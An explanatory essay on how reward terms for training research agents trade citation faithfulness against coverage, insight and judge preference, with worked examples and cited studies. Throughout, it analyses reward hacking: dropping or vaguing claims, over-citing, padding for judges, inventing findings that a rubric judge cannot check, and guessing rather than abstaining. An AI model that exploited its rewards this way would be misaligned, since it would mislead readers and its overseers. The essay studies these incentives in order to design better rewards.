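# Weighing faithfulness against coverage and helpfulness in the rewards that train research agents

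## What a research agent's reward has to balance

A research agent is a language model that answers a question by running many searches, reading the results and writing a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer research agents. In *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish short answers to objective questions from structured, cited reports on open ones. Reports are much harder to train for because there is no correct report to compare them with.

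Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent writes reports, a scoring procedure gives each report a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring kinds of report more likely. A good report should make statements that its sources support, deal with the whole question, offer some analysis, and appeal to a reader more than the alternatives do. The reward has to combine all of these qualities in one number.

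### From a question to a cited report

*Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four stages. The agent plans by splitting the question into smaller ones, turns those into search queries, explores the web with them, and writes the report from what it has found.

In a trained agent these stages usually run together in one loop. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes an openly released agent with 8 billion parameters that chooses at every step whether to think, call a search tool, write the answer, or cite. Each search adds its results to the text the model works from, and the loop runs until the model writes its answer. A citation marks one claim in the answer and points to the passage that should support it. In training, the agent could make at most ten tool calls per report.

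In an invented example, a user asks whether congestion charges in London and Stockholm have reduced traffic, and who has borne the cost. The agent searches, reads and writes a draft containing 20 claims, each a single checkable statement. A checker opens the page cited for each claim and finds support for 16 claims but not for the other four. The reward determines whether this draft counts as good and what training should do with it.

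### How one number changes the model

A developer could instead train the model to imitate expert reports. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this teaches formats and tool use well, but the model copies one particular way of breaking up a problem and learns little from searches that return useless results. Training on pairs of better and worse answers has a related weakness, since the comparisons are fixed in advance and the model never tries a different search. Reinforcement learning lets the model act and learn from the results.

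For short factual questions, developers can compute the reward by comparing the agent's answer with the known one. Long reports have no reference answer, as *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) points out, so developers combine partial scores, called reward terms. A second language model, the judge, usually does the scoring, often with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria that a person or model has written for that one question. According to *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), rubric rewards have become an increasingly common way to improve research agents.

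The usual method for turning these scores into training is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it for mathematics, and DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gives a compact statement of it. The model writes a group of responses to the same question. Each response receives a reward *r*, and its "advantage" is

advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

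Suppose the agent writes four reports on congestion charges and they earn 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the advantages are roughly −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training raises the probability of the text in the 0.9 report and lowers the probability of the text in the 0.5 report, while the other two reports have no effect in either direction. To keep each update small, the method clips how much a change in probability can improve the training objective and adds a penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model.

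The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with other responses to the same prompt. Training therefore reinforces a mediocre report if the others in its group are worse. If every response in a group earns the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that group, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) aims to fix.

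Credit also goes to the report as a whole, because standard GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response the same advantage. If the draft with 16 supported claims out of 20 scores above its group's average, training reinforces the four unsupported claims along with the rest. The model can still learn to avoid unsupported claims, but only over many groups, and only if reports with fewer of them tend to score higher.

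GRPO uses only the final reward, not the separate scores behind it. Suppose the reward is the plain average of a score for citation support and a score for completeness. A report with 0.9 for support and 0.5 for completeness earns 0.7, and so does a report with 0.6 and 0.8. Training then gives no preference to a careful, thin report over a fuller, sloppier one, because the developer chose to average the two scores.

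*DeepSeek-R1* notes that the reward "decides the direction of RL optimization". Shao and colleagues switched off DR Tulu's citation reward after 650 training steps because it had stopped improving the agent and the scoring slowed training badly. Citation quality later dropped, and they switched the reward back on for steps 3,350 to 4,000. I would treat this as limited evidence, because it is one run and the same team found similar overall performance with and without the citation reward in a separate comparison. Still, it suggests that a quality can decline once the reward stops measuring it, even while the overall score looks fine.

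Discovering the mistake late also wastes a lot of compute. DR Tulu's training used 32 questions per step and eight reports per question for 4,000 steps, or about a million reports, and took roughly 27,000 GPU-hours over 70 days. No person could read that many reports, so the agent learned from a judge model's assessments of their quality.

### True, supported, or both

Faithfulness, which some papers call groundedness, is the share of a report's claims that its cited sources support. In the congestion draft, 16 of the 20 claims are supported, so its faithfulness is 80%.

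Faithfulness differs from truth, as two claims in the draft show. One correctly states that London introduced its charge in February 2003, but the cited page is about bus speeds and never gives a starting date, so the claim is unsupported. The other states that Stockholm made its charge permanent in 2006. The cited news article supports this, but both are wrong, because Stockholm ran a trial in 2006 and made the charge permanent in 2007.

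The judge prompt in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) is an example of a faithfulness check. The judge receives a claim and the content of the cited page, and gives a 1 if the page supports the facts and a 0 if it contradicts them, omits them or leaves them unverifiable. The London claim gets a 0 and the Stockholm claim a 1. A checker who searched for evidence independently would reverse both scores. This second kind of check measures factual precision, the share of claims supported by evidence the checker finds, whether or not the report cites it.

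The draft's other three unsupported claims are more ordinary. One reports a fall in the number of cars entering the zone as a fall in journey times. *Nomad* (2026) gives an example of the same error, in which a report claims 15% revenue growth but its source gives 15% growth in users. Another misstates a figure from the page it cites. The last, that better-off drivers paid more of Stockholm's charge than poorer ones, has no citation, but we can suppose that a search would confirm it. Two of the four unsupported claims are therefore true, and one of the 16 supported claims is false, so 17 of the 20 claims are true, a factual precision of 85%.

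The distinction is older than research agents. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of news articles and noticed that a summary could add a correct fact, such as the year of an election, that the article never mentioned. They considered such additions acceptable if they made the summary better, but acknowledged that the field had no consensus. In their data, over 90% of the material from outside the article was wrong. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, instead found that much of the unsupported content was true and some of it was useful as background. Both papers studied small summarisers that did no searching, so their proportions are weak evidence about a current research agent.

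There is a decent case for rewarding a research agent for claims its sources support, as well as for true ones. A reader or judge can check support by opening one page, whereas checking truth means redoing some of the research. The drawback is that a faithfulness score also rewards claims that repeat the sources' errors. The score also depends on which text counts as the source. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators compared each sentence of a report with the plan and notes that the system's own components had passed to its writer. A sentence can match those notes perfectly even when the notes misstate what the web page says.

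### Coverage, insight and preference

Coverage is the share of a good answer's content that appears in the report. If a good answer on congestion charges would make ten points and the draft makes six of them, its coverage is 60%. Someone has to list the ten points, which is mostly what rubrics are for. In *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of research reports, 669 of the 1,099 criteria concern whether a report does what the question requires.

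Insight is a judge's score for analysis that goes beyond restating the sources. The congestion draft would score higher on it if it discussed whether traffic in London might have fallen anyway. Wu and colleagues split insight into reasoning and synthesis, and they have judges compare two reports side by side, because analyses can differ without either being deficient. They give the example of two reports on Japan's elderly consumers, where the more useful one depends on the reader. One models total demand to 2050 and tests its assumptions, while the other divides the market into groups and looks for business opportunities.

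Developers often measure user preference, the overall verdict on a response, as a win rate. This is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the agent's response to a reference model's, so 50% means no difference. A model judge can approximate human readers. The evaluator that Wu and colleagues built matched human choices on 69 of 80 pairs of reports, which is good agreement on a small sample.

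A reward based on reader preference still needs the other scores. Readers presumably want accuracy, but they can only penalize the errors they notice. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 language models as research agents and found that they consistently gave working links to relevant pages, but that factual support was their weakest dimension. A reader who clicks a link and finds a page on the right subject will tend to trust the sentence that cites it, whether or not the page supports it.

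### Where the aims pull apart

An agent can most easily get a perfect faithfulness score by writing almost nothing. A report whose only claim is that London charges drivers to enter the city centre, with a link to the transport authority, scores 100%, but it covers at most one point out of ten and answers neither half of the user's question. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes this as a blind spot about recall, because claims that the report omits, or words too vaguely to check, don't affect the score.

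Less extreme versions are more worrying because they look like improvement. Deleting the four unsupported claims from the congestion draft raises faithfulness from 80% to 100%. But the claim about better-off drivers was the draft's only answer to the question of who paid, so coverage falls from six points to five and the report no longer answers half of the user's question. A better agent would run another search, find a study on who paid, replace the London citation and correct the two errors. Its report would also reach 100% while keeping all 20 claims and all six points, so the faithfulness score alone doesn't distinguish the two reports.

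To make the four missing points, the agent has to write more claims, and each one could be wrong. If it doubles the draft to 40 claims and stays equally reliable, faithfulness remains 80%, but the number of unsupported claims rises from four to eight. If the missing points are harder to source than the ones it has already made, which seems likely, the percentage falls as well. *Cited but Not Verified* found that deeper searching lowered research agents' factual accuracy, even though their links worked as often as before. That finding is about how much an agent searches rather than how much it writes, but it gives some reason to doubt that more material fixes the problem.

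Developers have not settled on which of these qualities to reward. *O-Researcher* (2026) used GRPO with a judge that read the question and the report and scored comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. The other reward terms covered tool use and formatting, and none of the terms checked claims against their sources. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) scored both overall quality and faithfulness, including a check of factual claims against citations.

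When a developer adds a faithfulness term to the reward, or gives an existing one more weight, the retrained agent may write reports that are better supported but less useful. If the agent cut claims because that was the easiest way to raise its reward, the loss is a tuning problem, and a better reward, weight or training run would remove it. The loss is a capability limit if, for example, the agent cannot find a relevant study within its ten tool calls. With the same model, sources and search budget, no reward or weight will then put a supported claim from that study in the report. A single training run cannot distinguish the two cases, so the developer has to compare results across many rewards and weights.

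## Turning faithfulness, coverage and insight into scores

To compare rewards, a developer first has to turn each aim into a number. Each aim can be scored in several ways, and the choice matters because the agent learns to do whatever raises its score. The easiest way to get a high score is often something the developer didn't want.

### Faithfulness: DR Tulu's citation reward

A score based on the share of supported claims also needs a rule for claims that their sources only partly support, and for sentences like "the evidence on this is mixed", which most readers wouldn't expect to carry a citation. Shao and colleagues set rules for both when they built DR Tulu's citation reward, and they give the full formula.

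A language model first splits the report into claims and lists the snippets that each one cites. A snippet is a passage that a search returned, and each has its own ID. A judge then gives every claim two marks:

- **Support.** If the claim has citations, the judge reads all the cited snippets together and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. If it has no citations, the judge decides whether it needs one, and gives 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't.
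- **Relevance.** The judge gives 1 if the cited snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't. A claim without citations gets 1 automatically.

Shao and colleagues call the support mark "recall" and the relevance mark "precision", which can mislead a reader who knows the usual meanings. Citation recall is normally the share of claims needing evidence that actually have it, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Both usually describe a whole report, but DR Tulu applies them to a single claim, and its "precision" measures only whether the snippet is on topic.

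The reward combines the two marks with the F1 formula, a kind of average that falls to zero if either mark is zero:

claim score = 2 × support × relevance / (support + relevance)

It then averages the claim scores and adds a check on the IDs:

citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of valid citation IDs

An ID is valid if it belongs to a snippet the agent really retrieved. A report with no citations gets 0 for that part.

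Suppose a report makes ten claims, and all its IDs are valid.

| Claims | Support | Relevance | Score per claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cited and fully supported | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 cited and partly supported | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1 cited but unsupported | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 uncited, needing no citation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The claim scores add up to 8.33, so the average is 0.83 and the citation reward is 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.90. That is generous for a report in which sources fully support only five of ten claims. Partial support earns two thirds of a point, rather than the half one might expect, and the two uncited sentences count as successes.

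The agent could raise this score by finding better sources for the three weak claims. It could also delete those claims, which requires no searching and raises both the average and the full reward to 1.0. Making a claim vaguer can also raise the score. If the unsupported claim says that a charge cut traffic by 18%, the agent can replace it with "charges can affect traffic in several ways". If the judge agrees that this needs no citation, the claim goes from no marks to full marks, and the report's reward rises from 0.90 to 0.96.

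The relevance mark does little to prevent any of this. A snippet that supports a claim is almost always relevant to it, and a claim without support scores zero whatever its relevance mark. The mark also doesn't discourage excessive citation. Because the judge reads a claim's snippets together, the agent can attach four when only one supports the claim without losing any score, as long as the four seem relevant as a whole. The usual measure of citation precision would penalise the other three.

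The ID check guards against made-up citations, which are about the worst thing a research agent can produce. But it gives 0.4 to any report that cites real snippets, even if none of them supports the report's claims. Once the agent has learned to copy IDs correctly, every draft gets the same 0.4, so this part of the reward no longer helps distinguish between drafts.

A developer also has to decide what text the judge sees. DR Tulu's citation reward checks claims against the cited snippets, so a claim can fail even though another paragraph of the same page would support it. That pushes the agent to cite the exact passage, which also makes claims easier for readers to check. One judge prompt from Shao and colleagues, for checking claims against a cited web page, tells the judge to ignore claims whose page came back empty or as an error message. If only the title is available, the judge should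 count the claim as supported when the title suggests that the paper is relevant. This avoids punishing the agent for a paywall, but it also gives credit for citing a paper that neither the agent nor the judge has read. Judges also make mistakes even when they have the full text.

Copying retrieved text word for word is the safest way to make a claim match its source. Shao and colleagues mention that this can raise citation precision, and they rely on the rubric, a separate part of the reward, to penalise it.

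### Coverage: rubrics

DR Tulu's reward measures coverage with rubrics. The score for a report is

rubric score = sum of (weight × judge's mark) over all items / sum of the positive weights

where the judge marks each item 0, 0.5 or 1. Items that describe faults have negative weights. These lower the top of the fraction but don't enter the bottom, so a perfect report scores 1 and a sufficiently bad one scores below zero.

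An invented rubric for the congestion question gives weight 3 to reporting the effect on London's traffic, 3 to reporting the effect on Stockholm's, 4 to saying who bore the cost, and −2 to copying long passages. A report that deals fully with London and partly with Stockholm, ignores who paid and copies heavily scores (3 + 1.5 + 0 − 2) / 10 = 0.25. Without the copying it would score 0.45.

The agent can improve on that most quickly by saying something about who paid, which is worth up to 0.4. The developer presumably wants it to find a study. However, the judge in DR Tulu's rubric scoring is given only the question, the report and one criterion, with an instruction to judge nothing else. It has no sources to consult, so an invented finding about who paid can earn as much as a real one.

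How much this matters depends on the wording of the item. Shao and colleagues distinguish descriptive items, such as "the response should discuss benchmarks", from assertive ones, such as "the response should mention benchmarks A and B". An agent can satisfy a descriptive item with a passing mention or a fabricated fact. An assertive item at least requires the particular fact the item names. When a language model wrote rubrics from memory, 22% of the items were assertive. When it wrote them after a search, 56% were, and a separate fact-checking model gave those items a factuality score of 0.97, against 0.94 for the ones written from memory.

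Shao and colleagues also compared rubrics by training on them, in short runs of 500 steps. Before this training, the model averaged 54.7 over four benchmarks. It averaged 56.7 after training on search-based rubrics and 55.6 after training on rubrics written from memory. A single general rubric, which asked every report to be comprehensive, thorough, factual and coherent, brought the average to 54.8. It raised the score on a benchmark of scientific literature questions by seven points and lowered the other three scores. The differences between averages are small, and I would not put much weight on the exact order. The general rubric's result is more interesting, because the rubric named all the right qualities and still produced almost no overall gain.

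A rubric also doesn't score content that its author didn't think of. In a small demonstration, Shao and colleagues trained a model without search tools on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation. The rubric's only item was that the response should mention the first paper to propose the technique. Some responses contained Python code, which is useless in a survey, but no item penalised it.

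Their remedy was to let the rubric change during training. After the agent has written several reports on a question, a language model compares them and proposes new items, both for useful material that the existing rubric misses and for faults such as the stray code. The system discards any new item on which every report scores the same, ranks the rest by how much their scores vary between reports, and keeps at most five per question. Discarding items with identical scores makes sense for GRPO, which learns only from differences within a group. The drawback is that once every report shows a good habit, the added items no longer reward it, so the agent may gradually lose it. The items written before training stay in place throughout, which gives some protection.

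### Coverage: counting claims

Instead of writing an expensive rubric for every question, a developer can count supported claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* for a model that answers without searching. An automatic checker split each answer into claims and looked for evidence on the web. One reward term grew logarithmically with the number of supported claims, so each additional one added less than the one before.

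They counted supported claims because word count would also reward a longer answer full of errors. But the count doesn't measure whether those claims answer the user's question. In an early experiment, when asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and gave many correct facts about immigration law instead. Chen and colleagues point out that a model could even recite the same Wikipedia article in answer to every question.

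A research agent has even more opportunity to do this, since each search returns pages of true statements it can cite. If a developer rewards both a citation score like DR Tulu's and a count, a paragraph on the history of road pricing could score well on both.

The count also has no natural maximum, so it can't be averaged directly with a percentage. What a developer would like is recall, meaning the share of all the relevant facts that the answer includes. Chen and colleagues explain that this is hard to compute, because someone would have to find every relevant fact first. A common workaround is to pick a fixed number of expected claims, K, and measure recall against that. Jerry Wei and colleagues proposed this in 2024, together with LongFact, a set of questions that call for answers several paragraphs long. They called the combined score F1@K:

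- precision = supported claims / all claims
- recall = supported claims / K, with a maximum of 1
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1@K solves one problem with a pure faithfulness score. The congestion draft had 16 supported claims out of 20. If K is 32, the draft has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and an F1@K of 0.62. An agent that deletes the four unsupported claims raises its score to 0.67, while an agent that finds proper support for all four raises it to 0.77. Unlike plain faithfulness, F1@K rewards the research more than the deletion, though it still rewards deletion.

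The weakness of F1@K is K itself. If a user asks a narrow question that five facts would answer, a perfect reply has a recall of 5/32, or 0.16, and the agent can raise its score only by adding claims the user doesn't need, up to 27 of them. If a good answer would contain a hundred facts, recall reaches its maximum after 32, and adding the rest doesn't raise it. A developer could set K separately for each question, but estimating it well takes much of the same work as writing a rubric. K also doesn't specify which facts the answer should include, so the reply about immigration law would do just as well under F1@K.

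### Insight

Nobody can write down in advance what an insightful report will say, so developers either check for signs of analysis or ask a judge for an overall score.

Shao and colleagues tried the first approach in a test of 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, which medical experts helped prepare. One of the criteria, evidence synthesis, asks whether the report contains at least one statement about how several sources relate to each other, such as one building on or contradicting another. This is easy to check and fairly hard to dispute, but it is also easy to satisfy. An agent that learned to end every report by saying that two of its sources agree would pass, whether or not the agreement mattered. Shao and colleagues used the criterion only for testing, so the agent had no chance to exploit it.

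A high overall mark is harder to earn with one sentence, but it depends on what the judge finds impressive. A judge who reads only the report can't easily tell whether a conclusion follows from the sources or only sounds as if it does. This is a particular problem for insight because the most valuable sentences in a report often have no single source to cite. If a report compares London with Stockholm and concludes that exemptions explain the difference, that may be original and correct, or it may be a guess. Either way, a strict citation score penalises it and an insight score may reward it.

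The comparison by Shao and colleagues gives some indication that length alone is not enough to get a high depth score from a judge. On the scientific benchmark, OpenAI's research agent wrote answers more than three times as long as DR Tulu's. On a different benchmark, the two had almost the same depth score, at 45.2 and 44.5. WebThinker, an open system, wrote answers more than twice as long as DR Tulu's in its report-writing mode and scored only 35.4 for depth. This is only a rough check, because the lengths and depth scores come from different sets of questions and the systems differ in much more than length.

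### What judges and users prefer

A preference score doesn't require a definition of quality, because a person or a model picks the better report. The score then depends on what they respond to in the reports.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* describes one of the larger efforts to collect such choices for research reports. Sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree, compared pairs of reports on more than 5,000 questions. At least three experts judged each pair, and the majority choice was used. They were told to pick the better report overall, considering factors such as usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit with what the user wanted to know, but accuracy was not listed among those factors.

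Human reviewers and a checking model removed reports with evident factual errors or disorganised citations before the experts saw them. That is sensible if the aim is to learn about finer differences in quality. But the researchers used the experts' choices to train a model that writes rubrics, and then used those rubrics to reward research agents, whose reports during training are unfiltered and include ones with evident errors. The experts' choices contain little information about how much worse an error makes a report, so the model had little opportunity to learn this from them. A second reward term, a language model's opinion of each rubric's logic, coverage and relevance, wouldn't obviously fill the gap.

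Chen and colleagues used a model as the judge. It first writes its own answer to the question, then compares that with the answer from the model in training. The reward is 1 if the trained model's answer wins and 0 if it loses. They describe this as a guardrail against a loss of helpfulness, and it seems well suited to that. It would have caught the answer about Leon Wildes, for instance, if the judge's own answer dealt with the man himself. The reward gives much less guidance once an answer is good enough to win, because a narrow win earns the same as an overwhelming one. They also consider a model judge inadequate for assessing the accuracy of long answers, since the judge is itself prone to hallucination.

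Model judges have biases of their own. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tested three judges by taking answers that contained lists and padding them with reworded copies of the list items. Two of the judges nearly always preferred the padded version, while GPT-4 rarely did. Newer judges are probably harder to fool this way, but training an agent with reinforcement learning is a much more persistent search for weaknesses than a single hand-designed test. Fluent style poses a similar risk, since an agent can make a report more pleasant to read without doing any more research.

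A case from DR Tulu's development may be an example of this. Shao and colleagues trained one version from a model that had first imitated good examples and another from a model that had not. The second version earned a higher reward in training but did far worse on the benchmarks. The researchers suggest it may have learned to write reports that score well with the training judge, GPT-4.1-mini, whereas different models scored the benchmarks. They also suggest that when all the reports in a group are poor, differences in the judge's scores may reflect superficial features. These are conjectures, and the training and benchmark rubrics also differed, which could explain some of the gap.

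Repeating a judgement doesn't reveal this kind of bias. When Shao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the same responses twice, the average scores on two long-answer benchmarks differed by less than 0.3 points, but a judge that always gave higher scores to confident prose would be just as consistent.

### Keeping the scores apart

DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark of 100 open-ended research questions, half in English and half in Chinese, scores report quality and citations separately. For the quality scores, called RACE, judges mark each report for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. The citation scores, called FACT, include citation accuracy, which is the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to, and a measure of how many effective citations a report contains.

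In *AGENTICRAG-R1*, Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2026) report both families for an agent they trained to search, plan and revise its notes. They compared it with ReACT, which prompts a model to alternate between reasoning and searching.

| System | Report quality | Effective citations | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReACT | 42.21 | 4.69 | 23.78 |
| AgenticRAG-R1 | 43.60 | 20.42 | 32.34 |

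Report quality rose by 1.39 points and citation accuracy by 8.56. A developer who looked only at quality would have seen a gain so small that it could be noise, especially as Jiang and colleagues give no margin of error. The developer would also have missed that about two thirds of the better agent's citations still failed.

This improvement came even though no reward term checked citations. Jiang and colleagues trained the agent on short questions with known answers, and rewarded it for answering correctly, retrieving relevant documents and managing its notes well. Better searching plausibly gave the agent better material to cite, but the paper includes no test of this.

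Many papers report only one of the two families of metrics. Shao and colleagues report DR Tulu's DeepResearch Bench results on the four quality dimensions and measure citations on another benchmark. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* also uses only the quality dimensions, so we can't tell from its DeepResearch Bench results whether training on rubrics learned from preferences made citations better or worse.

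Concern that faithfulness and helpfulness might conflict goes back at least to 2023, when Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang audited four generative search engines, which answered questions in a few sentences with links to sources. Human raters tended to find the answers from engines with better citations less fluent and less useful. The researchers suspected that copying was partly responsible, since text copied closely from a page matches its citation but may not fit the question.

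More recent results are mixed. Among the systems that Shao and colleagues compared, some with better citations scored lower on comprehensiveness. Ai2 ScholarQA, which follows a fixed procedure for summarising scientific papers, had a citation precision of 92.4 and a recall of 81.2 on the scientific benchmark, against 77.4 and 43.1 for OpenAI's research agent. On DeepResearch Bench, it scored 35.1 for comprehensiveness, against OpenAI's 46.8. But ScholarQA was built for scientific literature and DeepResearch Bench covers general topics, so the comparison isn't a fair test of whether good citations make reports worse.

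Comparing one model before and after training removes some of these differences. Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's citation precision from 65.3 to 90.5 and its citation recall from 51.6 to 71.6. Over the same training, its DeepResearch Bench scores rose from 36.3 to 44.2 for comprehensiveness and from 35.3 to 44.5 for depth. Its citations improved as its reports became fuller, but it started with plenty of room to improve on both. A model already close to its limit might not be able to improve both at once.

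## What the reward pays for one more claim

DR Tulu's citation reward, F1@K and the rubric score all apply to finished reports, but an agent builds a report one claim at a time. Let *p* be the probability that the checker will find support for a given claim. Stating the claim raises the expected reward if *p* is above a break-even value, which depends on the scoring rule. Agents don't calculate this explicitly, but reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, so over many groups of reports it should push the agent towards keeping claims above the break-even value and dropping those below it.

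### Precision and the next claim

Under plain faithfulness (supported claims *F* divided by all claims *T*), a report's expected score is the average of its claims' probabilities of being supported. Adding a claim with a below-average probability lowers the expected score, so the report with the highest expected score contains only the claim most likely to be supported.

Chen and colleagues use *F*/(*T* + 1) instead. They added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero, but it also gives the model a reason to write more. A single claim that is certain to count toward *F* scores 0.5, while fifty claims that each have a 90% chance of counting have an expected score of 45/51, or 0.88.

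If the agent adds a claim to a report, the expected score becomes (*F* + *p*)/(*T* + 2). The addition pays when

(*F* + *p*)/(*T* + 2) > *F*/(*T* + 1)

Multiplying out gives (*F* + *p*)(*T* + 1) > *F*(*T* + 2), which simplifies to

*p* > *F*/(*T* + 1)

The congestion draft has 16 supported claims out of 20, so its threshold is 16/21, or 0.76. If all 20 claims had support, the threshold would be 0.952, and if only ten did, it would be 0.48. A claim with an 80% chance of support is therefore worth adding to a draft with many unsupported claims but not to a fully supported one. Judge errors discourage additions further. If the judge wrongly rejects one supported claim in 20, even a claim that the agent has verified has only a 95% chance of passing, which is just below the threshold for the fully supported draft.

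Chen and colleagues can lower the threshold with a bonus for detail, λ ln(1 + *F*), which grows only if the new claim has support. For the congestion draft, the expected changes from one more claim are

- precision: (16 + *p*)/22 − 16/21 = 0.0455*p* − 0.0346
- detail bonus: λ*p* × (ln 18 − ln 17) = 0.0572λ*p*

Their sum is positive when *p* > 0.0346/(0.0455 + 0.0572λ). The threshold is 0.76 at λ = 0. Chen and colleagues tried λ = 0.01, which lowers it only to 0.75, and λ = 0.1, which lowers it to 0.68. At λ = 1 it would be 0.34, and the agent would gain by stating some claims that are more likely to fail than to pass.

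As a report grows, each extra claim adds less to the logarithmic bonus but also changes precision less, and the two effects nearly cancel. With 80 supported claims out of 100, the threshold at λ = 1 is 0.35, almost the same as for the 20-claim draft. The bonus therefore gives the agent no natural place to stop, which leaves room for padding.

### A fixed penalty for errors

A developer who wants a threshold for adding claims that doesn't depend on the rest of the report can give 1 point for each supported claim and subtract *k* points for each unsupported one. A claim with probability *p* of being supported then adds *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive when *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

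| Penalty *k* | Threshold | Congestion draft's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 16 − 4 = 12 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 16 − 12 = 4 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 16 − 36 = −20 |

An empty report scores 0, which is higher than the draft's score at *k* = 9. Deleting only the four unsupported claims would raise the score to 16, but the agent can do that only if it can identify them.

The fixed threshold also disappears if the developer averages the claim scores instead of adding them. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores each pair of claim and source 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none, then averages over the report. If each claim in the congestion draft cites one source, the average is 0.6. Another claim has an expected score of 2*p* − 1, which raises the average only if *p* is above 0.8, the draft's existing faithfulness. The averaged score therefore has the same threshold as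 plain faithfulness and the same preference for a single safe claim. That preference does little harm in a score for comparing finished reports, but it would matter in a training reward.

### When the claim answers part of the question

All of these thresholds count supported claims equally. But the claim that better-off drivers paid more of Stockholm's charge matters more than most, because it is the draft's only answer to half of the user's question. In the invented rubric from the previous section, saying who paid was worth up to 0.4 of the rubric score. If the rubric score makes up a tenth of the combined reward, this item adds up to 0.04.

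An unsupported claim costs much less than one might think. Under smoothed precision, it lowers the congestion draft's score from 16/21 to 16/22, a loss of 0.035. The threshold then depends on how the judge credits the rubric item:

| What the item adds to the reward | Threshold if the judge credits only supported claims | Threshold if the judge credits any claim on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.76 | 0.76 |
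| 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 0.04 | 0.41 | none |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | none |

DR Tulu's rubric judge doesn't see the sources, so the right-hand column is the closer match. If a rubric item is worth 0.04, an agent increases its reward by inventing a finding about who paid, even if the citation check is certain to reject it. Raising the faithfulness weight would help, but it would also raise the threshold for including any claim that no rubric item mentions. Giving the judge the sources seems better, because it removes credit for the invented finding without raising the threshold for other claims.

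The same problem can arise even when the judge has the right answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, trained models that answer without searching. They sampled eight answers to each question from the original model, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and turned the supported ones into a checklist. Their recall reward is the share of checklist items that a new answer gets right. Contradicting an item lowers this reward exactly as much as omitting it, so recall alone rewards guessing at every item, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

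A second reward term discourages guessing by measuring precision on the items the answer attempts. Suppose a model has six of ten items right and none wrong, and could guess a seventh with probability *p* of being right. On average, the guess raises recall by *p*/10 and lowers precision by (1 − *p*)/7. If the two terms have equal weight, the guess raises the expected reward when *p* is above 0.59. If precision counts twice as much as recall, *p* must be above 0.74.

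### Guessing and abstaining

Most exams for language models also reward attempts and ignore errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a major reason why models still state falsehoods confidently after training. If a correct answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing never scores lower than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a rubric whose wording, they noted, might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a made-up fact.

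Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that searches and finds nothing still does better by guessing, as long as the grader scores a wrong answer the same as a blank. A research agent that fails to find a study on who paid has the same incentive.

Their remedy is to tell the model the threshold *t* in the question, and to penalize a wrong answer by *t*/(1 − *t*). This is the same rule as before, with the developer choosing the threshold first and deriving *k* from it. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

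The proposal is for questions with one answer, so it needs some adaptation for reports. Kalai and colleagues suggest that an open-ended response could count as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they think degrees of error would be more natural. Research reports need degrees of error. If each of 20 claims independently has a 98% chance of being right, the report has only a 67% chance of containing no error, and under a threshold of 0.75 the agent should decline to submit it. Scoring each claim separately avoids this.

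A report can also abstain in two ways. The agent can leave the subject out, or it can write that it searched for evidence on who paid and found none. Both score the same under a count of supported claims, but the second is much more useful to the reader. A rubric can reward it by giving, for example, 1 for a supported answer, 0 for an unsupported one, and 0.3 for an honest statement that the evidence is missing. Guessing then has a higher expected score than that statement only if *p* is above 0.3.

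Some evidence suggests that this kind of reward works for questions with checkable answers. According to *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for abstaining can cut wrong answers significantly without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. For a research report, the judge would also need to see the agent's searches, because otherwise the agent could get 0.3 on every difficult item by claiming to have searched.

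### When a vaguer claim beats an exact one

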